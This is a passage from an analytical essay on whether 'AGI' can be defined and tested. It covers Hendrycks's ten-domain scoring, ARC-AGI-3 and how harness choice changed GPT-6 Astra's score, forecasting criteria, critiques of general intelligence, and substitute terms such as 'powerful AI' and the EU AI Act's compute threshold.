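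Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
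| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. Typical questions in this domain are about the name of someone met the day before or the ending of the user's draft novel. Developers often work around the weakness by having a model reread a huge amount of text before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because one ability masks the lack of another, and they expect the workaround to fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

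Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, and 50% if the three memory domains counted double instead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but keeps only five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A machine with perfect cognitive scores but no body would be an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, but would score only 50% on this one.

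The weights matter less if a system needs full marks, since a system that has mastered every domain scores 100% under any weighting. But this is a high standard, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain. The domains include keeping a beat and quickly sketching as many things as possible, so many university graduates would probably fall short. If so, requiring full marks would exclude some of the people whom Chen and colleagues treat as clear cases of general intelligence.

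Two careful graders might also give the same system different total scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, with examples, but do not fix a set of questions. They left the questions open because a system can do well on a particular set without having the ability those questions are meant to measure. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available, and readers can decide whether the grading was reasonable.

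### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. If two chess players were equally strong, he would call the one who learned faster more intelligent, whereas Chen and colleagues thought it made no difference how long a chess master had taken to learn. A company can make a model skilled by training it on millions of examples, so skill alone is poor evidence that the model could cope with something unfamiliar.

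*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports this definition but doubts that everything we call intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiently. Still, the definition separates systems that score similarly on an ordinary test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at Chollet's puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

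Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The scoring measures how many actions a system needs. If a typical human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, then the AI's score for the level is

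(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 therefore scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a system that matches the human on the first four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concedes that choosing actions as the resource to measure is an "opinionated decision". The measure does not count thinking or electricity. Counting money instead would have given a very different result for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's best run on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

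When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The scoring formula defines the typical human as roughly the middle player among those who finished the level, so it leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

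### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves, and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize originally wanted official scores to depend on as little of this software as possible, because people can put their own intelligence into it. One specially built harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. The harness contained a strategy for some games and didn't make the model better at learning new ones.

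In July 2026 OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's harness was lowering the scores of OpenAI's models. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Once the record of a game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise a long history instead of deleting part of it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

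ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter.

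Both scores are valid. The adapter seems the fairer way to compare Astra with people, because someone playing a game remembers what she was thinking two moves ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because every model gets the same one. Some early reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. TNW adds that an older model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to finishing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

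ARC Prize had written in March that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when its average efficiency on unseen games at least matches that of humans. Astra did this with the adapter, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard after seeing the result.

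The other definitions give even less of a verdict on Astra, because nobody has published the result they call for.

| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Reference group | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Most" of it, with high autonomy | Humans, unspecified | No result. The nearest evidence is a test of work tasks in 44 occupations, on which Astra ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol |
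| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Performance across tasks | 50th percentile on most tasks, for Competent AGI | Skilled adults | No result |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Separate cognitive abilities | A profile, with no single pass mark | People tested on each ability | No result |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | 100% | Well-educated adults | No result. GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning new skills | Any skill a human can learn, as efficiently | Members of the public | 62.7% (Standard harness) and 99.9% (Provider Adapter) on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI |

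### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied competing definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from the public debate of 2023 to 2025 rather than quoting a particular person, and the paper's evidence predates Astra.

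Whether the systems count as AGI depends on the definition. They can qualify if AGI means outperforming people on a chosen set of tasks and everyone accepts the set as broad enough. They failed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues because they had almost no long-term memory, and Chollet's because the best entry in the 2025 competition for ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%. DeepMind's scheme put them at "Emerging". The economic definition could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Some researchers reject any single definition and would decline to give a verdict.

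Aguilera Briones also suggests why the claim sounds convincing. The phrase "a well-educated adult" brings to mind someone with a full range of abilities, including the ability to remember last week. But the claim compares the machine with this person only one task at a time, on tasks the machine's supporters have picked. A calculator outperforms a well-educated adult at long division, but nobody thinks it matches the adult overall.

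The preprint's framework, DAF-AGI, grades each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether breadth is essential, whether the definition is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition and who stands to gain from the verdict. No definition gets a high grade on all five criteria. Chollet's definition and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues get the best grades, and their grades are identical.

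Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the grading alone, and says that independent testing is still necessary. The grades are therefore one informed person's opinion. Some of the verdicts may be out of date. The failure on Chollet's definition depended on low scores on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra's results on the harder test that followed have removed that reason. The finding that the verdict depends on the definition is more secure, since readers can check it against the definitions. Aguilera Briones concludes that three of the best-known attempts to define AGI measure three different quantities rather than estimating the same one.

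### Whether the tests agree

Bridgman would have accepted one name for several tests if their results agreed wherever more than one applied. Tests of AGI do not meet this condition very well. Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations. TNW puts the gap at around 80 Elo points, which by the usual formula means Sol would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

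The AGI tests differ on which of two models is ahead. That is a worse disagreement than the one between mercury and alcohol thermometers, which gave different numbers between the fixed points but would both show that a kettle was hotter than a cup of tea. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially as TNW reports that Astra gained about 80 points on a different test of office work. Still, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales seems right that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test, as he told Information Age.

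An operationalist can accept all this and use a separate term for each test, such as "charter-AGI", "Hendrycks-AGI" or even "ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter", so that no one contradicts anyone else. But people could then no longer say much of what they want to say. For example, it would be trivial to ask whether ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of AGI if AGI were just whatever ARC-AGI-3 measures. Regnault's work on thermometers would make no sense on this view either, since he could not have found mercury thermometers unreliable if temperature were just whatever a mercury thermometer showed.

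Critics of operationalism also point out that agreement between tests is evidence only if we already have some reason to think the tests measure the same thing. Suppose a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly both read 37. *Operationism again* argues that the match means nothing, because no underlying concept connects the two measurements. The psychologist B. F. Skinner was sympathetic to operational definitions, but he wrote that Bridgman's claim that a concept is synonymous with its operations "cannot be taken literally" (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*). PhilPapers describes operationalism as now widely rejected.

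ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying the moves of human players. If AGI were whatever gets full marks on those games, this program would be AGI. An operationalist will answer that the test has to use games the program has never seen, and ARC Prize does keep 110 games private. That rule is sensible, but the reason for adding it is that replaying moves is obviously not intelligence, and we knew that before we had the rule. People who design tests of AGI are trying to measure something they already have in mind, even if only roughly.

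### Tests that wear out

A test can also stop measuring what it used to. ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for longer than most tests. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles, and the best competition score in 2024 was still 53.5%. ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for a much shorter time. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Less than six months after the release, Astra reached 99.9% with the adapter.

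A rising score may show that models have improved, but it may also show that developers have trained for the test. ARC Prize thinks this happened to some extent with its first two tests, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and learn from the correct solutions. ARC Prize found evidence of such training when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzle files represent colours by numbers, with 3 for green. The prompt did not explain this code, but the model wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, so it had probably seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

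Human exams have the same weakness. A driving test with a published route would soon measure how well people had memorised the route. Examiners can change the route. Similarly, ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers.

But changing the test is a problem for anyone who thinks the test is the definition, because the meaning of "AGI" changes with it and nobody can compare this year's score with last year's. Keeping the same test is also a problem, because developers start to aim for it and it gradually loses its value. ARC Prize can accept that the gap it measures is "definitionally a moving target" because its definition of AGI has stayed the same while its tests have changed. The tests are evidence about whether a system fits that definition.

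### Two forecasting questions

People who bet on AGI cannot leave the matter this open, because someone has to decide who won. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. Its criteria are about as operational as a definition can be. A single system has to

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a prize in a former contest for chatbots;
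- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?);
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

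The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game. This rules out a bundle of separate programs like MIRI's Kludge AI.

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the forecasters' median date was around 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although models had improved greatly. The criteria help to explain this. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so someone would have to organise a similar one. Developers have little reason to spend money on an Atari game from 1984. The strangest obstacle is the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. Developers train models on much of the internet, which contains plenty of SAT papers, so a newer model may be less likely to meet this condition even if it is much better at mathematics.

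A date like this also tends to move later while the question remains unresolved. Suppose a forecaster gives the question a 25% chance of resolving in any given year, which puts her median date about two years and five months away. If a year passes without a result and she still thinks the chance is 25% a year, her median moves a year later even though she has not changed her mind. Forecasters may also have become more doubtful about AI, and the median alone cannot rule that out. But a forecast about these four tests also depends partly on whether anyone will run them.

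The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, avoids this problem by leaving the decision to people. It asks its panel of experts when most of them will agree that AGI exists, defined as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional at every mainly non-physical occupation. In its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

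A question settled by expert agreement does not become outdated in the way a list of tests does. Nobody has to revive a chatbot contest to settle it, and the panel can consider evidence that no one thought of when the question was written. However, an outsider cannot check the answer by running a test, so the question loses much of what made tests attractive. Experts may also apply the definition more strictly or more loosely as they get used to better machines, so a forecaster has to predict how they will judge as well as what the machines will do. Popper's jury had a similar task and needed a clear law to apply. "Every occupation" is clearer than "most economically valuable work", but experts could still disagree about what makes one architect better than another.

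The two median dates are about 22 years apart. Much of that gap could exist even if both groups expected the same progress in AI, because a system that passed the four Metaculus tests might still be bad at accounting.

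## The view that AGI names nothing definite

Some critics doubt that "AGI" stands for anything definite, whether a real property or a result on a test. One reason they give is that general intelligence does not exist, which would make the term empty, like "Vulcan", the name of a planet that does not exist. Another is that people who argue about AGI disagree about what is worth having, which no discovery could settle. The term might also be incomplete because nobody has specified which tasks an AGI must do, just as "taller than" is incomplete until someone adds a name.

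### Phlogiston and general intelligence

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the term "AGI" is empty. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* quotes a summary of her case that she posted in October 2025. She compares general intelligence to phlogiston and the aether, two discarded scientific ideas, and writes that it "does not refer to anything real". She adds that a richer science can better explain anything the concept once explained. In her abstract for a Santa Fe Institute seminar, she asks scientists to help remove the term from research and policy.

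Chemists of the 18th century used phlogiston to explain a good deal. They supposed that everything that burns contains it and gives it off in burning. In their view, charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston, and a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can't absorb any more. They also thought that a metal heated in air crumbles to powder because it loses its phlogiston, and that heating the powder with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal.

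The powder weighs more than the metal did, which is odd if the metal has lost an ingredient. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed vessel and found that the total weight stayed the same until he opened the vessel and air rushed in. The tin had absorbed part of the air, which he later named oxygen. Oxygen explained burning and the recovery of metals as well as phlogiston had, and it also explained the added weight. But phlogiston theory had also explained why metals resemble each other, by saying they all contained phlogiston, and chemists had no good substitute for that explanation until they learned about electrons.

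The comparison therefore depends on what general intelligence explains and whether something else explains the same things better. Psychologists introduced the *g* factor because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* treats that pattern as well established and its cause as disputed. In the article, Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that the tests measure what a culture currently teaches and values. High school students now pass calculus, which was beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but that doesn't mean they are more intelligent than their ancestors.

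Psychologists have theories that explain the pattern without general intelligence. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are ten independent processes and every test uses six of them equally. Any two tests must share at least two processes, because there are only ten in total. The correlation between two tests is the number of shared processes divided by six, so it is at least 0.33 for every pair, even if no single process is used in every test. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed that separate abilities help each other grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns other subjects faster.

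Vallor is right, then, that there are candidates to replace general intelligence, but nobody has done a test comparable to weighing the tin. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the statistical method behind *g* can show that a common cause is possible but can't exclude other causes of the same correlations. This is a reason not to treat *g* as either proven or refuted.

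### Trade-offs between abilities

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Her reason is that some abilities interfere with each other. Computer scientists distinguish exploring from exploiting. Someone who always eats at her favourite restaurant exploits what she knows, but she will never discover a better one. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood lets human beings explore widely before they have to pursue goals efficiently. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. In the abstract for her Santa Fe Institute talk, *Transmission Versus Truth*, she extends the argument to old age, which she thinks suits people to caring for others and passing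 on culture.

This is a good argument against a single scale on which children have a little intelligence and adults have more, but a weaker one against broad competence. Sprinting and shot-putting call for different bodies, yet some decathletes are better all-round athletes than others. Gopnik's own account also suggests a way around the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, since people do each at a different age. A company could similarly run one copy of a model to try out strange ideas and another to carry out plans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single scale but keeps the idea of general intelligence, arguing that odd errors alone don't show that a machine lacks it.

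Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also denies that general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He develops the argument with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), using chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess. We also can't find our way by echoes, as bats do, and we rarely notice such gaps because they don't matter to us.

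Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and the theorem doesn't prevent one method from being better at all the problems people are likely to meet.

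Goldfeder and colleagues call a definition of AGI inconsistent if it uses "general" to cover only what humans can do. But "general" ordinarily means broad. A general store doesn't sell everything, and people are broadly capable even if bats and chess programs outdo them at some things.

4gravitons replies to Vallor that AGI makes little sense as a scientific concept but good sense as a product, like a word processor. Scientists would not treat "processing words" as one ability, but everyone knows roughly what a word processor does, and offices now employ few typists. AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them. It need not do every task, just as word processors changed secretarial work without doing all of it.

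I think this is the right answer to the charge of emptiness, because a word for a product doesn't have to name a hidden ingredient. But it doesn't make "AGI" exact. People learned what "word processor" meant from machines on sale, whereas the reply defines AGI by "enough tasks", which is as vague as the "most" in OpenAI's charter. The reply also depends on machines taking over intellectual tasks at about the same time. If they take over accounting ten years before management, there may be no particular year in which AGI arrives.

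### An essentially contested concept

People have argued for centuries about what counts as art or democracy, and these disputes don't seem to come only from confusing two meanings of a word. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested and gave seven conditions for them. AGI meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

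| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly. Companies treat AGI as an achievement, but some people would call it a disaster |
| The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole | Yes. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into ten domains |
| People can reasonably weigh its parts differently | Yes. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable |
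| The achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Chess once seemed close to the core of it |
| Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their reasons | Yes among specialists, often not among the public |
| The sides trace the word to an exemplar whose authority they all accept | Doubtful. The obvious candidate is the human mind |
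| Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Unclear |

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones. Chen and colleagues accept the human mind as their exemplar, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it, and Legg and Hutter thought human intelligence far too limited to define intelligence in general. There is some evidence that competition between definitions helps. Hendrycks and colleagues drew attention to missing long-term memory and Chollet to slow learning, and a single agreed test might have overlooked either. "AGI" therefore resembles "democracy" in several ways, but it may also be partly a confusion of different ideas.

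Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart say the argument persists because intelligence is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone cruel, for example, describes what she does and condemns it. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so anyone who lists the abilities that count as intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions in most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work, which leaves out a parent looking after her own child. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is no harder to test than many mental tasks. DeepMind's researchers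 set out only to create a common language for comparing models, but they then rejected purely economic tests because people value other things too.

These examples show that values affect the choice of definition, but not that every dispute about AGI is a dispute about values. Chollet thinks a system that learns slowly will cope badly with unfamiliar problems, and an experiment could prove him wrong. Health is also a thick concept, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, but whether someone has a broken leg is a matter of fact.

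Some disputes about AGI could survive any amount of evidence. Two people could agree on everything Astra can and can't do, and still disagree about whether it is AGI because one cares more about memory. More test results might persuade one of them to change her mind, but couldn't force her to. For example, someone who has to reintroduce herself to an otherwise capable assistant every day may come to think memory matters more than she had supposed. Other cases are clear. A pocket calculator isn't an AGI on any serious view, just as a hereditary dictatorship isn't a democracy. But if a law or contract depends on whether a disputed system is AGI, whoever rules on it will have to choose between values as well as establish facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the public should take part in such choices, and that they shouldn't be left to companies.

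### A term that needs a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove mathematically that "AGI" is incomplete. He replaces "A is an AGI" with

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

which says that agent A is an AGI relative to four other things.

- T is a set of tasks.
- μ is the mix, that is, how likely each task is to come up.
- Π is a rule for scoring the agent on a task, usually from 0 to 1.
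- B is a budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and tools.

The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a pass mark on all but a small fraction δ of the tasks in the mix. The others require it to adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, combine its skills, withstand small changes, pursue goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. The tool axiom requires tools to raise the agent's average score by some fixed amount, so, oddly, an agent that already scored 1 on everything without tools would not be an AGI.

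Majumdar's main theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. Suppose an agent passes every office task and fails every kitchen task, and that δ is 5%. It passes the breadth axiom if 2% of the tasks are in the kitchen and fails if 20% are. Majumdar's proof uses mixes of only one task each, which is a strange way to test for generality. But the office example shows that the point about breadth is sound.

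The further theorems are stronger than their proofs support. Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop an agent from counting as an AGI, provided there is some task it fails. The proof needs a change larger than δ. If δ is 5%, an agent that passes everything in the mix still qualifies after 1% of the mix becomes a task it fails. An agent that already failed 4% of its tasks would cross the limit after a change of just over 1%, but with any pass mark, a small change can fail someone who has barely passed. A theorem against universal robustness has a similar fault, because its proof works only if the agent is never allowed to do worse after the task changes.

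Another theorem is about learning from practice. On average, the gap between an agent's scores on *n* practice tasks and on new tasks is at most

√(2*I*/*n*),

where *I* measures how much the agent's final state depends on the particular tasks it practised. If *I* is 1 and *n* is 200, the limit is 0.1. Majumdar concludes that when *I* is small, good practice scores are poor evidence of ability on new tasks. But a small *I* makes the gap smaller, so the practice scores are better evidence.

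Majumdar also proves that an agent's average score under the least favourable mix of tasks equals its score on its worst task. He infers that every definition of AGI needs a mix. But the theorem suggests a definition that doesn't need one, which is that the agent passes every task on a list. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this by requiring full marks in ten domains. Such a definition still needs a list, so the claim that AGI is relative to a set of tasks holds up better than the claim that it is relative to a mix.

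The most ambitious theorem is that no computer program could reliably certify AGI. It relies on the mathematician Henry Rice's proof that no program can always tell from a program's code whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Rice's result depends on programs that may run forever. But Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, so a tester with a finite list of tasks could run an agent on each one until its budget ran out. Even where Rice's result applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still establish how a particular program behaves.

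Majumdar concludes that dates for the arrival of AGI "lack formal meaning" unless someone specifies the tasks. Many useful words are incomplete in this way. "Waterproof" needs a depth and a length of time, since a raincoat that keeps out a shower would leak at the bottom of a lake. Shoppers understand the word from context. "AGI" works just as well when speaker and listener have the same tasks in mind, or when the choice of tasks makes no difference, as with the calculator. In the dispute over Astra, the choice matters a great deal, and the two sides have to state their tasks before they can tell whether they disagree.

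### Giving up the word

At a Royal Society event, Vallor proposed that people ask what a machine does instead of whether it is intelligent. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, by malm, also quotes her complaint that "AGI is always in the future", which lets people ignore present harms. Less than a year later, OpenAI was saying that the AGI era had arrived, which dates her complaint but not her proposal.

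Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the case for this view at length in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term makes six existing problems in the field worse. It creates an illusion of consensus, encourages badly designed research, hides value judgements behind technical language, helps goals win support through luck or money, and leaves out people whom the technology affects. The sixth problem, which they call generality debt, is that developers can promise a general system and put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does and its performance on data it has never seen.

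They recommend that researchers

- state specific scientific, engineering and social goals;
- pursue many goals by many routes, and share computing power more evenly among them;
- include more disciplines and communities in choosing the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, and admit they can't rule it out. They reply that people want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word has cultural associations that no definition will remove. The second reply seems stronger, because Astra's score still appeared in headlines about an AGI era even though ARC Prize was careful about what its test could prove.

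Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the word "AGI" itself does harm. They do not measure how much worse the term makes things, and researchers also chase benchmark scores in areas where nobody mentions AGI. If the field insists on one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but harder to test than AGI.

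### Substitute terms

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", which Anthropic has since used in a forecast that gives a date. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, run as millions of copies and operate at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Anyone could check the number of copies and the speed, but the comparison with Nobel Prize winners is no clearer than the older definitions. Amodei's examples of relevant fields include programming, mathematics and engineering, none of which has a Nobel Prize, and "most" and "smarter" are as vague as they were in OpenAI's statements.

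"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its intelligence. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems could qualify. Historians would have to decide how large the change was and how much of it AI caused, which may take a long time. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the events began. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, suggested a more precise definition in 2020, in which AI speeds up the growth of the world economy about tenfold. Economists could measure that, but growth would depend on regulation and investment as well as on what the machines can do.

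LeCun has supported at least two replacements for the term "AGI". Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he favoured "Advanced Machine Intelligence". With Goldfeder and colleagues, he now prefers "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in human abilities. The group would measure how fast a system learns new tasks, which is an improvement on an endless list of finished skills. But their objection to OpenAI's definition, that its list of tasks keeps growing, also applies to their own, because the list of important things grows too.

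The European Union's AI Act comes closest to removing the indeterminacy. It regulates "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Two people who count the operations honestly should nearly always agree on whether a model exceeds that threshold. A common estimate of the count is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion values needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion fragments, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

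The uncertainty is now about whether training computation tracks the risk. Better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation, and the setting in which a model runs also matters. Astra's training was the same in both of ARC Prize's tests, yet its score depended heavily on the harness. The Act allows for this by letting a company above the line argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission add models below it. Both routes rely on the Act's underlying idea of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The computation threshold is a sensible first filter, but it does not define what lawmakers were worried about.

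### Coordinating around a vague goal

Defenders of "AGI" can reply that researchers don't need an exact goal to work together. Medical researchers have spent decades trying to "cure cancer", which covers many diseases and has no agreed end point. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that people adopted "AGI" to bring the field back to its original ambition after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Even Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues accept that a unifying goal can be valuable, and give the response to climate change as an example.

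A vague goal may attract more support than a precise one. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) observes that broad promises appeal to many kinds of researchers and investors, who can adjust their expectations after a disappointment. A promise of something specific, such as insulin, is harder to revise if it fails. Belsunces Gonçalves criticizes this vagueness because it also makes the promises behind AGI almost impossible to check.

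Coordination also had a downside for those outside the group. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term spread, told Scientific American that the term belittled researchers with narrower aims, although some of their work on games later helped the whole field. People who share a word may also coordinate less than they think. A psychologist who joins an AGI project to study memory and an investor who expects it to replace office staff can cooperate for years without noticing that they want different machines, until the company announces that it has succeeded.

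## Whether a claim can be tested when its key term has no agreed specification

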